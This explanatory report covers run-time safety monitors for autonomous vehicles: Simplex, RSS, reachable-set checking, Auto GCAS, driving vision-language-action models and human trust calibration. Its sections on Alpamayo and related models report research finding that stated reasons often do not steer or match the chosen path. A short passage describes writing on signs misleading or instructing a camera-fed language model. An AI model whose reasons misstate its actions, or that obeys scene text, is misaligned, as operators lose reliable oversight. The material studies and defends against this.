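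## Safety checks that run during operation

A truck following a valid plan can still come round a bend too fast for the water on the road beyond it. Engineers therefore add software that checks the vehicle from moment to moment and can override its decisions, an approach called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts. A primary controller drives the vehicle. It may be a neural network, a complicated planner or a human, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A monitor checks the vehicle's state and the primary controller's commands against a safety limit. When the vehicle is about to cross that limit, a switch gives control to a backup controller, which carries out a simple response such as braking to a stop.

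The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. Engineers certify its switch and backup controller in advance. ASTM has since published F3269, a standard for using the pattern in uncrewed aircraft, which allows several backup controllers for different dangers.

This approach is attractive because engineers only have to prove things about the simple parts. The proof doesn't get harder as the primary controller grows more complicated, and updates don't invalidate it, as they would a count of failure-free encounters. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the approach should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. A truck whose monitor stopped it at every bend would be safe but would never deliver medicine to the clinic.

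### The last moment to step in

The monitor must act while the backup controller can still keep the vehicle safe. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle in the constraint set. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 mph is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time.

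The boundary of the safe set is easy to calculate for a truck approaching water. A truck travelling at 16 metres per second (36 mph) and braking at four metres per second squared needs 32 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the truck every half second, the truck travels eight metres between checks, so the monitor has to intervene about 40 metres from the water.

The sensors must then detect water from 40 metres away. If fog cuts their range to 25 metres, the truck can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 12 metres per second or less. The monitor has to enforce that limit before there is any sign of water.

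Engineers often can't calculate the whole safe set of a complicated vehicle in advance. Instead, the monitor can predict during the journey where the primary controller's next command would take the vehicle, then simulate the backup manoeuvre from there. If the simulated vehicle breaks no limit and ends in a state it can hold indefinitely, such as a truck stopped on the verge or an aeroplane circling in clear air, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The vehicle starts in a safe state and takes a step only if a safe way out will remain, so within the model it can never get trapped.

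*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with such a check, even the backup controller does not have to be proved safe in advance. If the backup controller proposes a manoeuvre that fails the check, the vehicle uses the last one that passed. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

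### How much distance is enough?

The truck's stopping distance depends on an assumed braking rate. In traffic, the monitor also needs assumptions about other drivers. At the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such assumptions in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It aims for the car never to cause a crash and to cope with reasonable mistakes by others. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop others from hitting it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions a computer can check than about how to drive.

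The simplest condition is the minimum distance behind another car. Let *v* be the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, *B*. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond and accelerates at rate *a* until then. After that it brakes at only *b*, the least braking that the rule demands. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

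*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and the rear car may accelerate at two metres per second squared during a one-second response time. The rear car then brakes at four metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at eight. The minimum gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

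When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped too close to the car in front, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car in front, provided the assumptions hold and no car reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to confirm that the model is safe for movement along a lane, and derives monitors from the model to measure how well simulated cars follow it.

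The assumed values make a great difference to the answer. The table changes one at a time and adds the number of cars that a lane could carry per hour if each were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap:

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 26.3 m | 2,340 |
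| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,370 |
| Front car stops instantly | 81.5 m | 840 |

The theorem holds in every row, so an engineer can't use it to choose between them. If the front car brakes at ten metres per second squared instead of eight, it stops in five metres less. In the worst case, a car that kept the original gap of 56.5 metres would then hit it at about 14 mph. Assuming harder braking by the front car would cover this case, but the longer gaps would make traffic thinner, and human drivers would keep cutting into them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

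### Planning for every lawful movement

RSS compares the car with one other road user at a time and prescribes a response. A research group in Munich has developed a more general check. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other drivers following common-sense rules and lacks a formal specification for checking a car's planned path.

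In their method, an ordinary planner first proposes a comfortable path based on what other road users will probably do. The checker then calculates each road user's reachable set, which is everywhere they could lawfully be at each future moment. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still avoid all these regions. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory in which the car brakes or, if braking isn't enough, swerves into the next lane. This trajectory must end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.

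If the checker finds such an ending, the car may drive the first part of the proposed path. The checker has usually approved a new path with a later escape point by the time the car reaches the current one, so the car rarely needs the emergency ending. If the checker finds no new ending in time, the car follows the last approved path, including its emergency ending. It can return to normal driving as soon as a new path passes the check.

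Reachable sets grow quickly. Suppose another car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 2. Its possible positions span 5 metres after one second, 11 metres after 1.5 seconds and 33 metres after three seconds. A checker that required the whole proposed path to avoid these regions would reject most paths in city traffic, but the emergency ending only has to avoid them until the autonomous vehicle is safe.

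Gentler emergency braking is more comfortable, but it causes the checker to reject more paths. A car travelling at 12 metres per second stops in 1.5 seconds if it brakes at eight metres per second squared, but takes three seconds at four. With gentler braking, the checker must therefore look further ahead, where the regions that other road users could occupy are much larger. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses four metres per second squared as a compromise.

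Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the approach on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car took only safe paths, even in a demanding test where the planner ignored all other road users and so contributed nothing to safety. However, because the traffic was replayed, the test could not show whether the car's emergency braking would surprise the driver behind. In separate trials, Pek and Althoff fed random steering and acceleration commands to a BMW 7-series test car. They also measured how often the checker intervened in recorded urban traffic, and concluded that it could prevent many accidents without making the car overcautious.

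An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was less satisfied with the 2020 results, finding the control conservative, with low speeds and stop-go movement. The expert pointed to an example in which the car drives around a pedestrian on the pavement in case the person steps into the road. Many parents would want this beside a school, but a car that did it for every pedestrian on a busy shopping street would hardly move.

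The checker also has to be fast. Pek and Althoff consider planners that produce 20 or more new paths a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds to check each one, and they describe their method as fast enough for real-time use. The amount of computation depends on how many road users are nearby. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore calculate a rough answer first and refine it if there is time. The rough answer overestimates where other road users could go, so the car stays as safe on a crowded street but hesitates more.

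The method guarantees safety only if human drivers obey the law, according to Scimex's *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*. A checker that assumed pedestrians cross only at crosswalks would have left Elaine Herzberg's path out of its predictions, much as Uber's software did in 2018. Pek and Althoff say that their prediction adjusts to individual road users who break the rules. This adjustment could have helped in her case, because the car detected her early, but it helps less when someone first breaks a rule one second before a collision.

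Later systems use the same check in other designs. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every behaviour the car can choose, such as following a lane or overtaking, must supply its own emergency path along with its plan, and further fallback layers take over if a plan fails the check. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachable sets to driving decisions proposed by a language model.

### A monitor beside a fighter pilot

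The US Air Force already uses run-time assurance with a human as the primary controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in the autumn of 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted for the third time for the student to recover, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

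Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path, plus a safety buffer, touches the ground, the system takes over. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. F-16s always use the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, so engineers could verify it in advance and pilots know what to expect.

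The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering, because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots do that.

In 1995, researchers studied when an intervention is needless by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rate the timing and their anxiety. From the results, the designers concluded that the system doesn't disturb an alert pilot if it waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. At the average rate of descent in the Arizona dive, an aircraft loses at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

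Pilots can also interrupt the manoeuvre, switch the system off, or choose a mode for low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever a part it depends on has failed. Without that last rule, a faulty navigation unit could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98%, but that figure doesn't separate missed dangers from needless recoveries. The Arizona recovery is clear evidence that the monitor can act in time when a human can't, but it is weaker evidence for road vehicles because the F-16's task is simpler. The ground doesn't move, so the system needs no assumptions about how it will move. Pulling up is also nearly always the right response to approaching ground, while a car that stops suddenly may cause a crash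 behind it.

### Needless stops and repeated switching

Designers of any monitor have to balance missed dangers against false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Lift doors can reopen whenever something might be in the way, because the passengers lose only a few seconds. A needless stop by a road vehicle does little harm in an empty car park but may cause a crash on a motorway. A single threshold for both places will make the vehicle stop too readily on the motorway or not readily enough in the car park.

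A simple switch can also make the vehicle alternate between its two controllers. Suppose a car must keep 56.5 metres behind a truck. The backup controller brakes at 56.4 metres and the primary controller accelerates at 56.6, so the car jerks back and forth for miles. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out parts and makes passengers uncomfortable.

One way to prevent chatter is to use a margin, as with changes of plan, so that the backup controller takes over at 56.5 metres but hands back control only at 62. Another is to keep the backup controller in charge until it meets a separate condition, such as completing its manoeuvre or getting a human's permission. Waiting for permission can leave a truck on a railway crossing if the dispatcher is busy.

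Another kind of monitor avoids the sudden change. It calculates which commands would keep the vehicle in the safe set and picks the one closest to the primary controller's command. If the planner's command is to accelerate at 1 m/s² but the truck must slow by at least 0.5 m/s², the monitor applies a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² instead of an emergency stop. This takes more computation, and engineers need a mathematical model of how each command changes the vehicle's distance from danger.

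Monitors can also conflict. One might stop the truck before deep water while another keeps it off railway crossings. If the flood begins just beyond the tracks, stopping for the water may leave the truck in front of a train. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design that deals with the most critical danger first, much as a pilot would, so the aircraft may leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but the switch that chooses between them becomes the difficult part.

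### When the monitor has the same false information

A monitor can't prevent a collision with something that is missing from its data. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the monitor shares the planner's world model, both will miss the same pedestrians. A Cruise car that pulled over in 2023 was no longer tracking the woman underneath it, so a monitor using the same data would probably have let the car pull over.

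*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the vehicle only from faults in the complex controller. The complex controller, the monitor and the backup controller may share an operating system as well as sensors. If the operating system crashes, all three stop working.

To detect such failures, engineers can add monitors that check whether each component is still sending regular signals and whether its readings are plausible. In the space-debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, run-time monitors detected faults researchers had deliberately introduced into the robot. This is useful evidence, but only about faults that somebody has anticipated. A plausibility check would catch a water sensor that reported a depth of minus three metres, but not one that reported ten centimetres when the water was sixty centimetres deep.

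Independent sensors offer stronger protection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two separate systems to be able to detect any object, and aim for no more than one death in a billion hours of driving. If two systems fail independently, each can make a dangerous mistake once in about 32,000 hours, because the chance of both making one in the same hour is then one in a billion. By the zero-failure calculation, engineers need about 95,000 hours of data without a dangerous mistake to show that each system meets this rate, instead of three billion hours to test the pair together.

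The saving depends entirely on the two systems making mistakes independently. If only one in a hundred of the first system's mistakes coincides with a mistake by the second, perhaps because spray from a lorry affects both, dangerous mistakes become about 300 times as frequent as the target. To rule this out, engineers have to test the systems together in the conditions most likely to affect both.

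### A safe action can be the wrong one

Even with perfect sensors, most of these monitors check only for physical danger. A car that creeps past a stopped school bus while no child is near may keep every distance that RSS requires, and a truck can deliver the medicine to the wrong clinic without coming close to hitting anything. A monitor that checks only distances and speeds would not intervene in either case, because those measurements don't show what the bus's flashing lights mean or which clinic needs the medicine.

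Some monitors check more than distances. Sifakis and Harel (2022) note in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that software can generate a monitor from a rule in temporal logic. The school-bus rule G(*s* → ¬*p*), which forbids passing while the stop signals are on, could become a monitor in this way. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for uncrewed aircraft that has a monitor at every layer, including one that checks how the mission planner assigns tasks. Such monitors can catch a wrong choice if somebody has written down what makes it wrong, but nobody has a complete rule for when crossing a flooded bridge is worth the risk.

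A rule monitor also needs accurate information about the situation. A monitor that took the value of *s* from the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin would have let the Waymo car pass the school bus. A monitor that also used the signals from the car's cameras might have detected the conflict and held the car in place until the bus moved or a second person had looked. With this check, the car would wait longer behind some buses that are merely parked.

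## Decisions made by neural networks and language models

Many contextual decisions are hard to reduce to written rules, so some developers use examples to train neural networks to make them. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program's output resembles the examples. An end-to-end driving network takes in camera images and outputs a path, with no hand-written steps in between. It might learn to wait behind school buses from recordings of drivers who waited.

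In the taxi program by Alves and colleagues, the response to ice is a plan that a person can read and a model checker can test against every combination of beliefs. An end-to-end network contains no such plan for engineers to check. The parameters that make it wait behind a bus also affect how it merges and turns, so retraining it to fix one decision can alter others.

Vision-language-action models add a language model to the network. They take in images and text, write a short reason for what the car should do, and output a path. The chip company NVIDIA argues that systems with separate perception and planning can struggle in unusual situations, and that models able to reason step by step about cause and effect will handle them better. This is plausible because, although few driving recordings show a man waving at a truck from the far side of a flooded bridge, a language model has probably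 been trained on many descriptions of people waving others away from danger.

### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

NVIDIA publishes a family of these models called Alpamayo. The newest is Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's web page *LLM Info* (updated August 2026). Only the first model, with 10 billion parameters, has a research paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), but all three generations share the same basic design.

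The model takes as input recent images from several cameras, a record of the car's motion and, optionally, a text command. An encoder converts each image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model then writes a "chain of causation", a sentence that states a decision and its cause, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk.

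A second, smaller network, called the action expert, refines random numbers into a driving plan in ten steps. The plan consists of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. An equation of motion converts these into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The whole cycle took 99 milliseconds in road tests.

In each round, the action expert receives the language model's internal record of the images, the car's motion and the sentence. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the same arrangement. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but the design would also allow the expert to compute the path from the images without using the sentence.

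The first two generations also receive only four frames per camera, all from the last 0.4 seconds, so a flashing turn signal may be dark in every frame.

To teach the model to give reasons, NVIDIA had people label recorded drives. They first watched the two seconds before a driver acted and marked what might have caused the action. Then they watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence linking the cause to the decision. The list includes yielding, changing lanes, pulling over, and stopping for a red light or a school bus, but not asking a human for help or choosing another route. The model therefore learns decisions in the behaviour layer, and something else has to choose between waiting at the flooded bridge and taking the two-hour detour.

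Annotators look at the past part of each video first because hindsight makes it easy to invent a cause. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) reports that human raters judged a model's reasons less faithful to the causes in the scene when the model had seen the driver's future path. NVIDIA's labelling tool separates past from future for human annotators. But language models such as GPT-5 produced most of the labels. They received both parts of the video, with an instruction to look for causes only in the past part.

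In the last stage of training, the model earns rewards for a good path, a sound reason, and agreement between the two. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved agreement by 37%. Compared with a version that outputs only a path, the full model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often.

### Did the stated reason cause the action?

NVIDIA suggests using a driving model's written reasons to find out whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or the action itself. Sparrow and colleagues wanted instruments for a similar diagnosis. NVIDIA's approach works only if the written reason influenced the action. Better driving after training on reasons doesn't prove that it did, because the training might improve how the network interprets images even if the reasons the finished model writes have no effect on its actions.

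In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons written by four driving models. They made each model continue from the edited text and measured how far its path moved. Since a model may react to any change in wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

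They tried three of the models on the same set of 349 recorded driving events. The first three columns of figures show the average movement of the path, and the last covers only events in which the model's own reason named a direction, left or right:

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path went in the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
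| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

With the fourth model, ORION, which they tested on other scenes, rewriting the decision moved the path no more than a paraphrase did.

AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated reason, but changing the decision in the text moved the path by only 26 centimetres. Deleting the text had a larger effect than changing its meaning. The reason and the path probably agree because both follow from the same images and driving instructions, rather than because the reason determines the path.

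The meaning of the text clearly affected Alpamayo-1.5's path, but rewriting the decision moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. The path matched the stated direction in 46% of cases, no better than chance. This figure may understate how often the model follows its decisions, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, and some of Alpamayo's sideways decisions are "nudges", which NVIDIA defines as temporary shifts around an obstacle. A car that nudges left around a parked truck and returns to the middle of its lane will end up on the right if the road bends right. Measuring the car's largest shift from the centre of the lane would be a fairer test.

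In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect when they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reason with contradictory ones, but they tried this on only one scene. The average from 349 events is better evidence that the text has some influence. The text may have a lot of influence in other designs, such as the navigation model in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which writes its reasoning before its decision. When researchers gave this model plausible but wrong reasoning that still described the scene correctly, its decisions got worse.

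It isn't necessarily dangerous for the text a model writes to have little influence on the path the car takes. If the text wrongly states that the road is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should follow the cameras. But then the text can't also be used to explain what the car did. If the car drives past a school bus after writing that the bus's lights are off, engineers might spend months improving how it recognises lights, even though the path never depended on that sentence.

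Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason, then ran the model again. None of the new reasons described the erased object as still present, which is encouraging evidence that the text reflects what the cameras show. However, the new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new reason. The researchers give examples of this but do not report how often it happened.

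### Training and monitoring for agreement

Developers can train a model to make its reasons and actions agree, but this may make it somewhat less accurate. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the training methods that produced the most accurate paths were also among the most likely to produce reasons that didn't fit the action. A method called Pinocchio gave the best agreement overall, with path errors about 5% larger. That seems a small loss for the gain in agreement, although another AI model, Gemini, judged the agreement.

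Software could also compare the reason with the path while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this kind of run-time monitor and describes a practical difficulty. The reason refers to things in the scene, such as a stopped truck, while the path is a list of coordinates. To judge whether the path gives the truck enough room, the monitor needs the truck's position, so it must either have its own perception system or rely on the model's.

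The monitor would also need a good definition of disagreement. A monitor that stopped Alpamayo-1.5 whenever the end of the path contradicted the stated direction would have stopped it in 84 of the 155 cases. Agreement doesn't make a decision right, since a car that wrote "the bus's signals are off" and drove on would pass the check even if the signals were on.

### Checking an order that a language model has translated

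Language models can also translate a person's orders to a vehicle. For example, a dispatcher types an order in ordinary English, and the model turns it into a form that planning software can use. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the translation before the planner starts.

In their system, the language model translates the order into signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measurable quantities such as position to ordinary temporal logic. A filter splits the formula into parts. For each part, it calculates the set of all starting states from which the vehicle could satisfy it, using the same kind of mathematics as reachable sets. If the vehicle's state lies outside one of these sets, the filter rejects the order and identifies the part that failed. The language model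 then explains the problem to the human, who has to change the order.

In one test, a simulated school bus had to visit three stops and return to its starting point between 8:30 and 9:00. It could reach one stop only through a school zone that was closed until 9:00. ChatGPT-4o judged the mission feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no firm answer. The filter correctly rejected all three translations. Newer language models might notice the closed road, but the filter doesn't rely on them to do so.

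The filter accepted a feasible mission for a small drone, which then flew the planned route. When the researchers added an impossible requirement, to be in two separate areas at once, the filter identified that requirement as the problem, and the language model suggested visiting the areas separately. These demonstrations covered only a handful of missions, so they don't show how often the system would make mistakes in use.

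Splitting the formula also speeds up planning, cutting the time for the 30-second drone flight from 286 seconds to 41. However, some splits make the order stricter. The filter can replace "stay out of this area until you reach the first goal" with "stay out of this area throughout, and reach the first goal". Any plan that satisfies the second version also satisfies the first, but the filter may reject orders that the vehicle could carry out. If the dispatcher told the truck not to cross the bridge until she had agreed, the stricter version would forbid it to cross at all.

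The filter can also make the opposite mistake because it checks each part separately, a limit that Choi and colleagues acknowledge. A truck may have enough fuel to reach the clinic or to inspect the high bridge, but not to do both. The planner would then presumably fail to find a route, and the dispatcher would get no explanation.

The check does not establish that the formula means what the human meant. The paper's printed translations of the school-bus order contain several such errors. The order required the bus to return to its starting point after visiting the stops. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both wrote, in effect, F *start*, which means that the bus is at its starting point at some moment within the half hour. That is already true at 8:30, before the bus has moved, so a bus that finished at the last stop would satisfy the formula.

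Llama 4 made the bus visit the stops in a fixed order, which nobody had asked for. ChatGPT-4o put the lower edge of one obstacle in the wrong place, which could lead to a crash unless the filter and planner took the obstacles from their own map. In another mismatch between explanation and output, it banned the bus from a construction zone for the first 13 minutes, although it correctly explained that the work would not begin until the next day.

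The filter can't find such errors, because a vehicle may be able to carry out the wrong order. Reading the formula back in English might not reveal them either, as with the wrong kind of "until" in the school-bus rule. It would be safer to show the dispatcher the planned route as well, because she would soon notice that the bus never comes back.

### Writing in the scene

A language model that receives camera images may react to words on signs, posters or vans. It could mistake them for facts about the road, or even for instructions. Engineers can't simply make the model ignore all writing, because a handwritten "bridge closed" sign should change the vehicle's plan.

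Developers can limit the damage from misleading signs with checks outside the language model. A path checker that detects water will keep the truck out of it, whatever is written on a sign, and separate software can refuse a new destination that didn't come from the dispatcher. To find weaknesses before release, testers could adapt the image edits that Manalu and colleagues used by erasing the writing from a scene and checking whether the decision changes. A person would then have to judge whether each change is appropriate, because many signs are supposed to affect the decision.

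### Can anyone validate a learned driver?

Sifakis and Harel, continuing earlier work with Assaf Marron, argued in 2022 that no rigorous validation techniques exist for end-to-end learned driving. They proposed hybrid designs that combine learned and conventional parts, because they thought the task was too complex for traditional engineering alone. For example, neural networks could interpret the sensor data, and a program based on explicit models could make the decisions.

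Engineers can count failures for any software, including learned systems, and a path checker like Pek and Althoff's works however the path was chosen. Sifakis and Harel see simulation and testing as the only realistic way to validate a whole autonomous system, whatever its design. But a path checker deals mainly with collisions, and failure counts are harder to keep up to date for a neural network. Retraining can change the parameters behind every decision, so engineers have much less reason to carry over an old count than they do after updating conventional software.

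There is also little evidence so far that learned systems handle unusual situations better than hand-written rules do. NVIDIA's 12% improvement was measured against another neural network, so it shows that reasons help a learned system but does not compare learned systems with hand-written rules.

Tests by Chembu and colleagues raise doubt about whether driving models keep the general knowledge that makes language models attractive. The researchers asked 13 models which things in a scene affect the car. At a junction, for instance, the green light is why the car proceeds, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk could soon affect it, and a parked car doesn't affect it. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, though unreadable answers counted as wrong. The general-purpose model from which NVIDIA built it scored 71%.

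Training a model to drive doesn't have to do this much harm. Another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only two percentage points below its base model, and Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model was rewarded for. A low score doesn't prove that a car will drive badly, because a network may lose the ability to answer questions but keep the knowledge it uses to choose a path. Across the 13 models, the scores had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the paths, although such a small sample can't rule out a moderate link.

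Tests of the published Alpamayo models are weak evidence of how the software in cars will behave. NVIDIA describes them as teacher models that run in data centres, which developers use to train smaller models that fit a car's computer. It expects the first production vehicles with such models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A smaller model may copy its teacher well in ordinary traffic but differ from it in rare situations, which provide few training examples. Engineers therefore need to repeat the tests of decisions in rare situations on the model that will drive the car.

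## How human trust is measured and matched to the vehicle's ability

Engineers who can't fully validate a vehicle's decisions often rely on a human to catch the bad ones. This works only if that person can tell which decisions to question. A dispatcher who accepts every route will eventually accept a disastrous one, but questioning every route could take her about as much work as planning the journeys herself.

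*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides definitions that many later studies use. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse is rejecting what it can do. Too much trust tends to cause misuse, and too little tends to cause disuse. In one of the paper's examples of overtrust, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course and ran aground because its crew did not notice that the automatic navigation had failed. The paper also describes operators who rejected automation that could have helped them. Calibrated trust avoids both misuse and disuse, as Kraus et al. explain in *The more you know* (2019).

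### Why trust should vary with the situation

Trust that matches a vehicle's average ability can still lead to poor decisions. Suppose a truck makes 100 route decisions and 90 of them are right. Suppose also that overruling a wrong decision corrects it, while overruling a right one spoils it. Three dispatchers could then get very different results:

| What the dispatcher does | Right decisions in the end |
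|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 |
| Overrules ten decisions picked at random | 82 on average |
| Overrules the ten wrong decisions | 100 |

The second dispatcher relies on the truck 90% of the time, which matches its reliability exactly, but she gets the worst result because she knows how often the truck is wrong but not when. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

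A single machine can deserve very different levels of trust from one message to the next. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 people did two tasks at once at 100 simulated sites, with ten seconds at each. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target and reported any person who appeared in drone photographs. An automatic detector announced "danger" or "clear" before they looked at the photographs. Its overall reliability ranged from 62% to 70%, depending on the group.

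In the 62% group, the detector announced "danger" 44 times and was right eight times (18%). It announced "clear" 56 times and was right 54 times (96%). Someone who gave both messages 62% trust would trust "danger" far too much and "clear" far too little. A participant who accepted every "clear" and checked every "danger" could have got 98 of the 100 sites right, if she never missed a person when she looked.

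The right level of reliance also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose checking a river crossing causes a delay that costs $10, and a bad crossing would destroy a $200,000 truck. If the dispatcher's check always catches the mistake, it is worth making whenever the chance of a bad crossing is above one in 20,000. She could rightly believe that the truck judges rivers correctly 99.9% of the time and still check every one. On a dry motorway, where a wrong turn adds ten minutes to the trip, the same belief would justify not checking the truck's decisions.

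Her own ability matters too. If the truck is right about rivers 80% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, she shouldn't overrule it just because she disagrees, even though its record is poor. She would do better to call someone who can see the water.

Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024) argue in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* that calibrated reliance requires passengers to know when to trust the vehicle and when not to. The information a passenger needs depends on the weather, the traffic, the vehicle's abilities and the passenger's own experience. Their example is a tired mother who takes a robotaxi through heavy rain with her teenage son. The car can handle the rain, but she has never ridden in a robotaxi and can't know that. Her son trusts it more readily, though he has no better evidence.

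### Questionnaires, behaviour and body signals

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues published the most widely used questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and again in a journal in 2000. People rate how much they agree with twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive".

Although the questionnaire is popular, HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) notes that its developers reported no test of validity, which would check whether the scores really measure trust. They tested single words and did not report how they turned these into the statements in the finished questionnaire. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the questionnaire skews answers towards positive ratings. It may still be useful for comparing two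 displays, if the bias affects both equally. A high score for one display is weaker evidence that people trust the vehicle, and the questionnaire does not measure whether that trust is justified.

Researchers can instead record what people do, such as how often a driver takes the wheel. This measures reliance directly, without interrupting the driver with questions. But Chung and Yang point out that reliance also depends on workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill. In their experiment, participants earned up to ten points per site for keeping the circle on target and up to five for finding threats. A participant who accepted a "danger" alert without looking may have trusted the detector or been busy earning points with the joystick.

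Eye trackers show where a person looks and for how long. Other sensors record electrical activity in the brain or tiny changes in sweating. These methods provide a continuous signal, but Guo and Yang (2020) warn in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* that such sensors can be intrusive or sensitive to noise. The signal can also be hard to interpret, since a driver may sweat because she distrusts the car or because a lorry has just cut in front of it.

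| Measure | What it captures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The person's stated attitude | Wording, memory, and one score for many situations |
| Reliance | Whether the person accepts, checks or overrules a decision | Workload, rules and confidence in her own skill |
| Gaze | How closely the person watches the vehicle or the road | Boredom, curiosity or a duty to watch |
| Brain activity and sweating | Arousal and mental effort | Traffic, heat, movement and other stress |

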